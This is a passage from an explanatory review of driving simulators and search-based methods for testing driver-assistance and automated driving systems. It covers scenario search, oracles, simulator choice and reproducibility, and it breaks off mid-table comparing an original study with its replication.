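# Driving Simulators and Benchmarks for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems, and the Case for Shared Experimentation Frameworks

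## Testing a driving system in simulation

A driving simulator is a program that computes a virtual road, the traffic on it and the motion of a car, so engineers can test driving software without putting a vehicle on a street. Car makers, their suppliers and university researchers use simulators to test two kinds of product. An advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) helps a human driver with part of the task, for example by braking in an emergency or keeping the car in its lane. An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole task, at least under stated conditions. Nobody can simulate every situation such a system might meet, so much research goes into programs that find the situations where it fails.

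The line between ADAS and ADS follows J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE that sorts driving automation into six levels. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) counts levels 0 to 2 as ADAS and levels 3 to 5 as ADS. A level 0 system only warns the driver or steps in for a moment, as automated emergency braking does. A level 1 system steers or controls speed, and a level 2 system does both while the driver stays responsible. A level 3 system drives by itself in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi, needs no such person within its stated conditions, and a level 5 system has no limits on conditions. Many papers use "ADS" loosely for all of these levels, so readers may need to check what a study tested.

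Most autonomous driving systems work in stages. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect data, a perception module identifies what is on the road, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. Some newer systems are end-to-end, meaning that one trained neural network maps the sensor data directly to driving commands.

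### Why engineers simulate

The most direct way to learn whether a car drives safely is to drive it a long way and count the crashes, but fatal crashes are rare. In 2013, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the probability of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. A fleet that has driven n miles without a death can claim reliability R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). For the human death rate and 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, even if no one died. To estimate the death rate to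 within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

Fleets have grown since then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so the smaller of the two distances is now plausible for a large operator. But driving that far still takes too long to test each software change. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, point out that software changes can require new evidence, and that road tests expose other people to the failures that testers hope to find.

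Testing a dangerous situation in a simulator takes only computing time. Engineers can repeat the situation, vary it and run many copies in parallel. Waymo says it has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation. But every virtual road, sensor and tyre is an approximation, so results can differ from what a physical car would do. Researchers call this difference the reality gap.

### The parts of a test

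In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) worked with the automotive company IEE to test an emergency system that brakes for pedestrians, using the commercial simulator PreScan. The braking system is the *system under test*, whose failures the testers want to find. Its sensor component measures where objects are and how soon the car would hit them, its camera component decides whether an object is a pedestrian, and its controller applies the brakes.

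A *scenario* consists of a road, its conditions, and its traffic participants and their behaviour over time. Testers describe it with parameters so they can vary it. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used nine parameters. Four covered rain or snow, fog, visibility and the shape of the road. The other five were the car's initial speed (1 to 90 km/h) and the pedestrian's speed (1 to 18 km/h), direction and two position coordinates.

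The simulator then moves forward in small time steps. At each step it computes what the sensors would report, passes that to the system under test, receives the braking command and moves the car to match. This is a *closed loop*, meaning that the system's actions change what it senses next. Replaying a recorded drive lacks that feedback. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai likens replay to walking into a video in which the other cars ignore whatever the visitor does. Even in a closed loop, other road users do not necessarily react to the car. The pedestrian in the PreScan study, for example, walks in a straight line whatever the car does.

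Once a run has ended, testers apply two different rules to the recorded positions and speeds. The *test oracle* declares the run a pass or a failure. In the PreScan study a failure needed three things together: the pedestrian came within 50 cm of the zone that the car's sensors cover, the system was more than 50% certain that it was looking at a pedestrian, and the car still hit the person at more than 30 km/h. The *fitness function* instead gives a score for how close the run came to a failure. A search needs that score, because an oracle alone treats a miss by ten centimetres and a miss by fifty metres as the same result. (Some simulators also give a pass and then a failure for the identical scenario, which researchers call a flaky result.)

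Tests also vary in how much of the car is real. In model-in-the-loop testing, the driving logic is still a computational model, such as a block diagram in the modelling tool Simulink. Software-in-the-loop testing connects the actual driving software to the simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical equipment, such as the electronic control unit that will go in the car, and feeds it simulated inputs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical car drives among virtual traffic. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that these labels do not fully specify which components are real, so a careful report lists each real component.

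### A braking example

For example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when its emergency-braking system detects a pedestrian standing 20 m ahead. The brakes take 0.3 s to act, and the car then slows at a constant rate. It covers about 4.2 m during the delay and needs a further v²/2a to stop, where v is the speed and a the deceleration.

If the car decelerates at 8 m/s², braking takes about 12 m and the car stops after about 16.2 m in total, nearly 4 m short of the pedestrian. At 6 m/s², braking takes about 16 m and the total is about 20.2 m, so the car hits the pedestrian.

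In both simulators, the driving software detected the person at the same distance and braked after the same delay. Only the tyre and brake model differed, and that turned a pass into a failure. The difference between the two models is modest, equivalent on a level road to a friction coefficient of about 0.8 in one simulator and 0.6 in the other.

Whether a test counts as a failure also depends on the oracle. Braking at 6 m/s², the car has slowed to roughly 6 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. That is not a failure under the PreScan study's 30 km/h rule, but *OpenSBT* (Sorokin, Munaro and Safin, 2023) demonstrates its testing software with a rule that counts any contact at a speed above zero as a failure.

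If a tester varied the speed, the car would start to hit the pedestrian at about 56 km/h in the simulator with stronger brakes and at just under 50 km/h in the one with weaker brakes. An algorithm that maps where the system fails would therefore place the boundary differently in each simulator.

### Searching for failures

Four of the nine parameters in the PreScan study describe road and weather, and these four alone allow 11,242 combinations. One run took 1.2 minutes on average, so trying every combination once, with the speeds and positions held fixed, would take more than nine days. With just five values for each of the remaining five parameters, testing every combination would take about 80 years.

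Testers have to choose which scenarios to simulate. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers, distinguishes scenarios based on expert knowledge, scenarios taken from recorded driving data, and scenarios found by a search algorithm. In the third approach, search-based testing, a program called the *testing algorithm*, or test generator, chooses the scenarios. The most common kind is modeled on biological evolution.

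The algorithm starts with a sample of scenarios, called the population. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues varied theirs by choosing road and weather settings that covered as many pairs of values as possible, and speeds and positions that lay far apart. The simulator runs every scenario, and the fitness function scores each run. To select parents, the algorithm repeatedly draws two scenarios at random and keeps the better one.

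Next it recombines parents in pairs, so a new scenario might have a car speed close to one parent's and a walking speed close to the other's. Mutation then changes some values by a small random amount, for example from 50 to 52 km/h, and brings any out-of-range value back within its limits. The simulator runs the new scenarios, and the loop repeats until time runs out. Both operations must keep each scenario physically consistent. For instance, a scenario without fog must keep the maximum visibility.

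Running the simulator takes up nearly all of the search time. At 1.2 minutes a run, a population of 50 takes an hour per round on one machine. Sorokin and colleagues shorten this by running several copies of CARLA, an open-source simulator, in parallel. Another way to save time is to use a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation that guides the search or replaces some of the simulator runs. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) classifies 14 such techniques, eight of which use the approximation to estimate the fitness score.

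### Two goals at once

One score is often not enough to guide a search for test scenarios. Sorokin and colleagues simulated a pedestrian stepping out from a hidden position on a straight road. They looked for scenarios that minimized the smallest distance between car and pedestrian and maximized the car's speed at that moment. The pedestrian-warning system in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) needed three fitness functions at once. A tester could add such goals into one weighted score, but would have to choose the weights, and each search would produce only one compromise between the goals.

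NSGA-II, an algorithm used throughout this literature, avoids the weights. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) bases it on dominance. One scenario dominates another if it is no worse on any goal and better on at least one. Suppose that the car passes the pedestrian at 0.2 m and 3 m/s in scenario A, at 1.0 m and 9 m/s in B, and at 1.5 m and 6 m/s in C. B dominates C because it is closer and faster. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is closer and B is faster. NSGA-II therefore puts A and B in the first rank, or front, and C in the second.

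In each round, NSGA-II pools the current scenarios with their offspring, which doubles the population, and then fills the next population front by front. Because old scenarios compete with new ones, good scenarios are not lost by accident. The last front is usually too big for the places left, so NSGA-II selects the scenarios with the fewest close neighbours. For each goal, it sorts the front, measures the gap between each scenario's two neighbours and scales that gap. It then adds up each scenario's scaled gaps across all goals. Scenarios at the ends of the sorted front always come first. Without this step, the search could end up with many near-copies of the same near miss.

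The search returns the best trade-offs it finds, which may not include any failures. With a very good braking system, they would all be near misses. Sorokin and colleagues therefore keep the oracle separate from the fitness function and apply it to the final set. Their CARLA demonstration also shows why searching can work better than relying on intuition. One region of failures identified by the analysis was at car speeds below 8.33 m/s (30 km/h), whereas a tester relying on intuition would probably have started with fast cars.

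### Scoring a system and comparing algorithms

If a search algorithm finds 40 collisions overnight, the braking system may be poor or the algorithm may be good at finding them. We can't tell which from the count alone.

One question is how good the driving system is. Answering it requires testing every system under the same conditions, ideally ones that resemble real driving. Waymo's road statistics, for example, show 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. SafeBench does something similar in simulation, running driving systems through predefined scenarios in CARLA. Sorokin and colleagues note that users cannot plug in a different algorithm for generating critical scenarios.

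A search is poorly suited to this purpose because it deliberately collects hard cases. In one example from the PreScan study, 21% of the first 1,200 scenarios were failures. Some rounds later, 42% of all 3,367 scenarios were failures, even though the braking system had not changed.

The other question is how well the algorithm finds failures. To test this, researchers change only the algorithm and keep the driving system, simulator, parameters, oracle and time budget fixed. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared plain NSGA-II with a version that steers the search towards regions where failures have been common so far, and the steered version found 78% more distinct failures. This result measures the search algorithm rather than the safety of the brakes, and it comes from one braking system in one simulator. Nejati, a co-author of that study, revisited it with other colleagues in 2023. They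 called it uncertain how far such results carry over to similar systems, and asked for frameworks that would apply these techniques across many systems and simulators.

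## Choosing a simulator

How well a test result carries over to real driving depends first on the simulator, because a test can expose only failures whose causes the simulator models. For example, tests can't show the driving software failing to detect a pedestrian if the simulator gives it everyone's exact position, or the car skidding if its tires never slip. So it makes sense to choose a simulator first by the failures one hopes to find, and then by price or convenience.

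By 2023, research papers had mentioned 181 simulators that could test at least one ADAS or ADS function. *Choose Your Simulator Wisely* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the influential ones by the job they do. Traffic-flow simulators such as SUMO use simple rules to move vehicles through a whole city. Sensor simulators produce camera images and lidar data. Driving-policy simulators are for research on decision-making, and mostly show traffic from above and omit sensors. Vehicle-dynamics simulators compute how a particular car brakes and turns. Comprehensive simulators, such as CARLA and PreScan, do several of these jobs.

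Simulators also differ in how the driving software connects to them. With a programming interface, a Python or C++ script reads the sensors and sets the steering, throttle and brakes. Many research systems instead use ROS 2, a set of software libraries that lets the parts of a robot send each other messages. Car-industry engineers often connect a controller built in Simulink. A team may choose a simulator for its connection before comparing realism, because moving a Simulink controller to a simulator that doesn't support Simulink may take weeks.

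### CARLA

CARLA is a free, open-source simulator of mainly urban driving that runs on Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine. *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (Kaur, Taghavi et al., 2021) describes CARLA's client-server design. The server simulates the world and generates the sensor data, and Python or C++ scripts connect to it as clients. One script can drive the car under test while another controls the traffic. Road layouts use OpenDRIVE, a standard file format for road networks.

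CARLA's main strength is its sensors. Li and colleagues compared four open-source simulators, and only CARLA offered all five of the sensor types they listed: colour cameras, depth cameras, event cameras (which record changes in brightness), lidar and radar. Testers can also vary much of the scene. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026), a testing infrastructure for CARLA, lets an algorithm change the routes and start times of vehicles and pedestrians, the position of obstacles, the timing of traffic lights, and the clouds, rain, wind, fog and sun.

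Rendered images let a simulator expose errors in how a driving system interprets what it sees. In one demonstration, a system built on a vision-language model (a neural network trained on both images and text) stood still for a long time because it had mistaken a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. This failure could not have happened in a simulator that gives the system the correct meaning of every sign.

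CARLA models vehicle motion more simply. Kaur and colleagues see this as a deliberate trade-off between a realistic scene and exact vehicle physics, and Li and colleagues do not list vehicle dynamics among the tasks they would use CARLA for. Users who need a finer vehicle model can attach Project Chrono, a separate physics engine.

A higher CARLA version number does not always mean a newer release. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) announced a move from version 4.26 of the game engine to version 5.5, with better lighting and more detailed surfaces. According to CARLA's list of changes, the same release replaced the physics engine PhysX with Chaos, remodelled 13 vehicles and added potholes and speed bumps to one town. Version 0.9.16 came out nine months later and continues the line on the old game engine. It was still the newest release on CARLA's website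 in April 2026.

A new physics engine can change braking distances, and such a change turned a pass into a failure in the braking example above. Until someone has checked, it is safest to treat the two lines as different simulators. Testers also may not be free to choose between them, since Drivora's installation script requires the CARLA version that each driving system was written for.

*CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) lists several additions useful for testing. The server now exchanges ROS 2 messages directly, without the separate bridge program that added delay in earlier versions. Traffic can now keep to the left, as in Britain, India and Japan. Many pedestrian models can now use a wheelchair, so testers can check whether a perception module mistakes a wheelchair user for a cyclist.

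CARLA is free to license, but rendering sensor data takes computing time. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scenario in CARLA or BeamNG.tech took from tens of seconds to several minutes to run.

### BeamNG.tech

BeamNG.tech grew out of BeamNG.drive, a computer game whose selling point is how its cars bend and break. BeamNG's own engine uses soft-body physics, which models a car as point masses joined by springy beams, so the frame can twist under load and a car drives differently after a collision. Most simulators treat the car's body as a single rigid block.

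Whether a simulator needs detailed vehicle physics depends on the test. Realistic crumpling adds nothing to a test that stops at the first collision, but it is needed to test what the driving software does after a light first impact has bent a wheel and left the car pointing the wrong way. A test at high speed on a sharp bend may also need detailed physics, because the suspension and tyres determine whether the car stays in its lane.

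Researchers often use BeamNG.tech to test lane keeping on generated roads. The testing algorithm proposes a short series of points, a script draws a smooth road through them, and the driving system tries to follow it. The run fails if the car leaves its lane. The scenario parameters define the shape of the road, and the algorithm searches for combinations of bends that make the run fail. A research competition for test generators uses this set-up.

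Testers use an open-source Python library, BeamNGpy, to control the simulator, place vehicles and attach sensors. According to BeamNG's documentation, the sensors include cameras, lidar, ultrasonic sensors and an inertial measurement unit (which measures acceleration and rotation). Version 0.39, released in August 2026, added a faster ROS 2 link that bypasses Python, although BeamNG warns that this first release may have problems. The simulator also has a link to Simulink.

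Connecting a driving system to a simulator can still be awkward. For *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues linked BeamNG.tech to FrenetiX, a motion planner that also runs in a research Volkswagen at the Technical University of Munich. The two needed different supporting software, so the team ran the simulator on Windows and the planner in a Linux environment within Windows.

BeamNG is weaker at simulating traffic. As of August 2026, its documentation still listed no automatic traffic generation and no support for traffic laws. Testers have to set a path for every other car in advance. Version 0.39 added commands that read and switch traffic lights, so testers can now script a junction with signals, but they still have to write the rule that counts running a red light as a failure.

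BeamNG gives academics free access on application and sells licences to companies. It released six versions between April 2025 and November 2026, and BeamNG (2026) lists 0.40 as the newest. A study needs to state which version it used, because an update can change the system being tested. For example, the release notes for 0.39 list a reworked version of the adaptive cruise control built into 0.38, and a fix for a timing error at the start of scenarios that could leave them in an invalid state.

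### PreScan

Siemens sells PreScan (now called Simcenter Prescan) to car makers and suppliers. It has been on the market since 2006, ten years longer than CARLA by Li and colleagues' dates. PreScan usually simulates the scene and the sensors (radar, lidar, cameras or ultrasonic), while the engineer's controller runs in Simulink. MathWorks' *Simcenter Prescan* page describes MATLAB and Simulink as the engineer's main interface for building and testing algorithms.

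PreScan suits tests of a single ADAS function such as emergency braking. Suppliers often have the controller as a Simulink model long before they have a finished product, and they know which sensor the car will carry, as in the pedestrian-braking study by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues. PreScan also supports later tests with real parts. Kaur and colleagues describe a laboratory where the real car stands on a roller bench and wheeled robots with car-like bodies stand in for traffic.

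PreScan offers sensor models at several levels of detail. A simple model may report every object within range, while a physics-based one computes how different materials reflect the signal. The choice affects test results, since a braking system that receives a complete list of objects will rarely brake late because of a weak radar echo. To interpret a study that uses PreScan, readers therefore need to know which sensor model it used.

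Search algorithms need to run many scenarios, which used to be clumsy in Prescan. Whenever an engineer changes a scene, the Simulink model has to be regenerated. With 50 objects and 120 active lights, this took 40 seconds in the mid-2025 version, and Siemens' *Simcenter Prescan 2511* reports 4 seconds for the next version. In the newest version, 2606, engineers can run complete simulations from Python and read the sensors during the run, as Siemens' *Python in the loop* explains, so some teams may be able to do without Simulink. This release also reads OpenSCENARIO 1.2 and 1.3, a standard format for describing how traffic participants move.

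PreScan requires a commercial licence, usually together with licences for MATLAB and Simulink. Its source code is closed, so an outside researcher who doubts a sensor model cannot inspect it. A university group without a licence also cannot rerun a PreScan study to replicate its results.

### Other simulators in the literature

*IPG CarMaker* is a commercial simulator known for its vehicle dynamics. It dates from the 1990s, and Li and colleagues attribute its standing to long partnerships with vehicle manufacturers and large amounts of measured data. It suits questions such as whether a given car stays stable when the software brakes in a bend. CarMaker can also give the driving software the true positions of surrounding objects instead of simulating raw sensor data. Version 15.0 added the effects of glare and rain to this idealized sensor, which makes it more realistic, but it still does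 not give the software a camera image.

ESI Group's *Pro-SiVIC* competes with PreScan on sensor simulation for ADAS and connects to outside tools for vehicle control. It appears in this literature mainly because researchers ran the same pedestrian-warning test in both programs and got different results. The latest version found among ESI's downloads is *Pro-SiVIC 2021.0* (2021), so anyone planning to build on it should first ask whether the company still maintains it.

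The *Udacity simulator* came from an online course on self-driving cars. Students drove a virtual car around a track, recorded the camera images with the steering angles, and trained a neural network to imitate their driving. The program is small and open, which made it popular for experiments on steering networks, but by 2023 Li and colleagues listed it as no longer maintained. The *Donkey simulator* serves a similar purpose for the Donkey Car, a camera-equipped model car that researchers can build cheaply. It is attractive because the same steering network can drive the virtual car and then the physical one. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that success on such a scaled platform does not by itself establish anything about full-size vehicles.

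### Light simulators

CommonRoad, MetaDrive and esmini leave out much of what makes CARLA slow. The driving software typically receives the true position and speed of every road user instead of sensor data. The car follows a kinematic model, which computes motion from geometry alone. The usual one, the bicycle model, treats the two wheels on each axle as one and computes the car's turning rate as v·tan(δ)/L, where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles.

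The bicycle model's formula has no friction term, so it computes the same turn on wet and dry roads. Suppose a car takes a bend with a radius of 50 m at 60 km/h. It needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, or about 5.6 m/s². On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the tyres can supply roughly 7.8 m/s² and the car gets round. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4, they can supply only 3.9 m/s² and the car slides out of its lane, which the model does not predict.

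CommonRoad is a two-dimensional environment for motion planners, MetaDrive is used mostly to train and test driving policies, and esmini plays scenarios written in OpenSCENARIO. All three are free.

Light simulators can save less time than expected. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues found that an emergency-braking test ran 1.8 times faster in a light simulator than in CARLA, and that a motorway test of the FrenetiX planner ran 4 times faster in CommonRoad than in BeamNG.tech. One likely reason is that the driving software takes time in either simulator. If a detailed run takes a minute, three hours are enough for 180 detailed runs or, at these speedups, 324 to 720 light ones. Little is lost by using light runs to test a planner that doesn't use images. But light runs don't test a perception module, so some researchers use both light and detailed simulators in the same campaign.

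### How often studies use each simulator

CARLA is the most common simulator in published counts. In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of the reality gap and found CARLA in 45 of them. IPG CarMaker and Unity followed with 16 each, Simulink (with MATLAB) with 13 and SUMO with 12. Neither BeamNG nor PreScan is on their list of platforms named in at least five studies.

*Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento et al., 2025) reviews 110 papers on rare and dangerous situations. CARLA appears in 21 of them, LGSVL in 12, SUMO and Simulink in 5 each, and BeamNG in 4.

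CARLA's share is 19% in both reviews. Adding the counts to get 66 studies out of 345 would not mean much, because a paper about dangerous scenarios and the reality gap can appear in both collections and be counted twice. The reviews also covered different kinds of work. In the reality-gap review, 76 studies used a full-size vehicle, which probably helps explain why a car-industry tool like CarMaker ranks so high there.

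The categories also differ between reviews. LGSVL and the Udacity and Donkey simulators all run on the Unity game engine, so one reviewer may list a study under "Unity" and another may list it under "LGSVL". "Simulink" may refer to a complete simulation or to the controller attached to PreScan. Twelve of the corner-case papers named no simulator. The figure of 181 counts simulators rather than the studies that used them.

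The counts leave out unpublished work at companies. Shimanuki and colleagues note that industry leaders keep much of their method secret, so commercial tools are probably more common in practice than in papers. The counts are still useful to a researcher who wants to compare a new testing algorithm with published results, since there are many such results for CARLA and few for PreScan.

### What happened when LGSVL ended

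Even a popular simulator can be discontinued. LGSVL, also known as SVL, was an open-source simulator from the electronics company LG. In 2021, Kaur and colleagues named it and CARLA as the two best choices for testing a complete self-driving system. LG discontinued LGSVL the following year.

Testing methods that researchers built on LGSVL have become hard to reuse or move to another simulator. Cheng and colleagues give two examples, AVFuzzer (2020) and BehAVExplor (2023), which both search for scenarios in which a driving system breaks safety rules. Each has its own way of describing scenarios. Two of the three people behind Drivora had also worked on BehAVExplor, which came out a year after LG stopped developing the simulator.

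Moving such a method to another simulator requires finding or redrawing the maps, rewriting the scenarios for the new simulator, reconnecting the driving system and checking that the fitness function still measures the same thing. Even then, results from the old simulator do not carry over. If the algorithm finds fewer failures in CARLA than it did in LGSVL, the cause may be the algorithm, the cars, the roads or a mistake in the move.

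LGSVL was one of seven open-source simulators that were no longer maintained in 2023, out of 29 in Li and colleagues' table of influential simulators. The seven also included Udacity and Microsoft's AirSim. Another seven had gone a year without an update. Of the 17 closed-source simulators in the table, 15 were still active. Paying customers are one plausible reason, but a commercial product that failed early would probably not have become influential enough to be listed.

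Researchers can make scenarios easier to move to another simulator by describing roads in OpenDRIVE and traffic in OpenSCENARIO instead of using one simulator's own commands. CARLA 0.9.16 can also export its environments, including their materials and physical properties, to a format that other programs read, but the export does not include traffic behaviour or the link to the driving system.

### Scenes built from recordings and generative models

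All the simulators discussed so far render worlds that people have modelled by hand or by formula, and a camera image from CARLA still looks like a good computer game. In 2021, Kaur and colleagues reported that Waymo and Uber did not use highly detailed simulators and therefore did not test perception in simulation. Two newer techniques aim to make simulated images more realistic, and CARLA has offered both since September 2025.

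Neural reconstruction makes a simulated street look like the real one by building it from a recorded drive. A program fits a three-dimensional model to the camera and lidar data, adjusting it until images rendered from the model match the recorded ones. The program can then render the street from positions where no camera had been. CARLA does this through NuRec, a tool from NVIDIA. Users can load ready-made scenes from an NVIDIA dataset, move or reconfigure the cameras, and shift the car somewhat from its recorded path.

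Generative restyling changes the look of finished simulator output. NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer1 takes a video from CARLA and a written prompt, and produces new versions with different buildings, vehicles, weather or light. A tester can use one simulated drive to show the same junction at dusk, in snow or as if in another city.

Both techniques are most useful for testing perception, and both restrict what a search algorithm can vary. The bends in a reconstructed street are fixed by the recording, so an algorithm cannot tighten them to see when lane keeping fails. The recording also contains little information about the far side of a parked van or the view from two lanes over, so the images are likely to get worse the further the car strays from the recorded path. This is a particular problem for failure testing, because a car that swerves or skids leaves that path. As in any replay, the recorded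 pedestrians do not react to the car unless someone adds a model of their behaviour. Reconstruction improves only the images, and the car's braking still depends on a separate physics model.

Restyled video has a different weakness, which is that the image may not match the simulator's record of the scene. If the generative model smudges a lane marking or turns a distant cyclist into a bush, the test may record a failure when the driving system misses something the image did not show. CARLA's developers present the tool mainly as a way to enlarge training data and explore unusual cases. For a closed-loop test, it would also have to produce a consistent new image at every time step, fast enough for the search to be practical.

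This area is progressing quickly. UniSim (2023) and HUGSIM (2026) run reconstructed scenes in a closed loop, and in February 2026 Waymo announced a generative simulator called the Waymo World Model. Lambertenghi and colleagues call it a "capability announcement, not independent validation". They also point out that an image is still synthetic even when a program has learned its appearance from real measurements. A realistic image is a reason to expect that the driving system will react as it would on the road, but testers still have to check that it does.

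### Matching the simulator to the test

The table describes each simulator as it is usually used. A tester can sometimes add what a simulator lacks with extra work, for example by scripting traffic in BeamNG.tech or attaching a more detailed vehicle model to CARLA.

| Purpose of the test | Suitable simulator | Failures it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| A complete driving system in city traffic, with cameras or lidar | CARLA | Loss of control that depends on the exact tyres, suspension or damage of a particular car |
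| Lane keeping on generated roads, or driving after a first impact | BeamNG.tech | Wrong decisions in dense traffic, and broken traffic rules that nobody has scripted |
| One ADAS function with a known sensor and a Simulink controller | PreScan | Bugs and delays in the production software, if only the Simulink model runs; weak or false sensor signals, if the sensor model is a simple one |
| Braking and stability of a specific car | IPG CarMaker | Objects that the camera software overlooks or misjudges, if the test supplies true positions |
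| A motion planner in very many traffic situations | CommonRoad, MetaDrive or esmini | Late or missed detections, skids, and longer braking distances on wet roads |
| A small steering network, with a cheap physical check | Donkey simulator (Udacity for repeating older studies) | Nearly everything that involves junctions, pedestrians or the weight of a full-size car |
| Perception on real streets | CARLA with NuRec | Failures far from the recorded path, on other road shapes, or caused by people reacting to the car |

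## Choosing the driving system to test

The choice of driving system limits which failures a study can find. An emergency-braking function can brake too late, too weakly or for no reason. A complete driving system can also run a red light, block a junction or suffer a software crash. A testing algorithm may be better at provoking some kinds of failure than others, so a comparison of algorithms on one system may not hold for another.

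Systems also differ in how much of their internals a tester can see. Liao and colleagues define black-box testing as working only with a system's inputs and outputs. White-box testing gives full access to the internals, and grey-box testing gives partial access. More access gives a tester a better chance of explaining a failure.

### Single driver-assistance functions

Emergency braking is a narrow task, so its failures are fairly easy to define and explain. The system that Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested outputs three values: the time to collision, the certainty that an object is a pedestrian, and whether the system has requested braking. Time to collision is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed, so a pedestrian standing 20 m ahead of a car moving at 10 m/s is 2 seconds away. When the time to collision falls below a threshold, the sensor component passes the object's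 position to the camera component.

These values help locate a fault. If the car hits someone whom the camera component recognised with 90% certainty, the fault probably lies in the braking decision or the brakes. If the certainty was 10%, the camera component missed the person. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues were looking for braking faults, so their search favoured scenarios with high certainty. A tester looking for overlooked pedestrians would have to favour scenarios with low certainty.

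A pedestrian-warning system only alerts the driver. Unless the simulation includes a driver who reacts, the car follows the same path with or without the warning. Testers therefore look for missing, late or false warnings instead of collisions. For lane keeping, they measure how far the car strays from the centre of its lane.

### Small steering networks

A lane-keeping system can also be a single small neural network, like the steering networks that researchers run in the Udacity and Donkey simulators. Such a network takes little computation to train and needs no map, so researchers can repeat a search many times or test several versions.

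But a lane-keeping network's failures are harder to explain, because the network produces no list of objects and no planned path. The tester sees an image, a steering angle and the car's position. If the car drives off a bend, the network may have misread the lane marking, or it may have steered too little for other reasons. The failures are also nearly all of one kind, since the network only has to stay in the lane.

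### Complete driving systems

Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware are two widely used open-source systems that do the whole driving task. Both consist of modules that exchange messages, so a tester who records the messages can trace a collision step by step. If the car hits a cyclist, for example, the tester can check whether the perception module reported the cyclist and, if so, whether the planned path left enough room and whether the control module followed it.

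Testers who are not looking for perception failures can also leave out the perception module and give the planner the true positions of all road users, as light simulators do.

Setting up a modular system takes a lot of work. Apollo and Autoware use different messaging software, and each needs detailed maps in its own format. Li, Sifakis and colleagues had to prepare the roads in four map formats and write a bridge program connecting Apollo and Autoware to CARLA to put four driving systems in the same traffic situations (*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2024).

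End-to-end systems have fewer internal signals to inspect, because there are no messages between modules to record. They also need simulated sensor data, so a simulator that supplies only positions cannot test them. A driving system built on a vision-language model may also output text about the scene, which can help explain a failure such as mistaking a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. However, the text does not necessarily show what caused the driving command.

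Cheng and colleagues provide an infrastructure with 12 driving systems, including modular, end-to-end and vision-language ones. At every time step, it records each system's internal logs and the positions of all road users. It also lets one system drive several cars at once. In one such test, three cars ended up in a deadlock, which a test with only one car under the system's control could not have found.

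### Which systems researchers test

Lambertenghi and colleagues classified 235 studies of the reality gap by the system tested. A study can belong to more than one category. Eighty-nine studies (38%) tested no driving function. Forty covered camera perception, 37 a full driving system, 36 vehicle control, 18 planning or the prediction of other vehicles' paths, and 17 lidar perception. Only three covered systems that reason with a large language model or similar model.

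Among the studies that tested full systems, 29 used modular systems and 8 used end-to-end systems. Among the vehicle-control studies, 11 covered lane keeping or lane changing, 10 adaptive cruise control and 6 emergency braking.

The collection's subject explains why so many of its studies use no driving function. For example, researchers can check whether simulated lidar resembles real lidar without running any driving software. A collection of papers on search algorithms would include fewer such studies, because searching for failures requires a driving system to test.

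The 40 camera studies also need careful interpretation, because an error in one module does not necessarily mean that the car would crash. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image may detect the person in the next, in time for the car to brake.

Many systems are also unavailable to other researchers. For instance, the emergency-braking system in the PreScan study belongs to a company. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' collection, 188 of the 235 studies (80%) reported no public code, data or other test material.

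### The same algorithm on a second system

Researchers can check whether an algorithm's advantage carries over by running it on another driving system. Nejati and colleagues did this in 2023 with NSGAII-DT, the steered version of NSGA-II that had found 78% more distinct failures than plain NSGA-II in the PreScan study.

NSGAII-DT steers its search with decision trees. A decision tree sorts scenarios by asking simple questions about their parameters, such as whether the car's speed is above 40 km/h. The algorithm works as follows:

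1. The simulator runs a varied set of starting scenarios.
2. The algorithm builds a tree that separates failures from passes. Branches where failures are common become critical regions.
3. NSGA-II searches inside each critical region and creates new scenarios only within its limits.
4. The algorithm builds a new tree from all scenarios so far and repeats the search until time runs out.

Three engineers at IEE said in interviews that the trees' descriptions of critical regions also helped them debug the system and identify hardware changes that would make it safer.

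The replication tested an automated valet parking system. The driver leaves the car at the entrance of a car park, and the car drives itself to a free space, using lidar and an emergency brake. In the test, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. Nejati had worked on the original study, but Sorokin and Safin ran the replication.

| | Original study (2018) | Replication (2023) |
|---|---|---|
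| System under test | Emergency braking | Automated valet parking |
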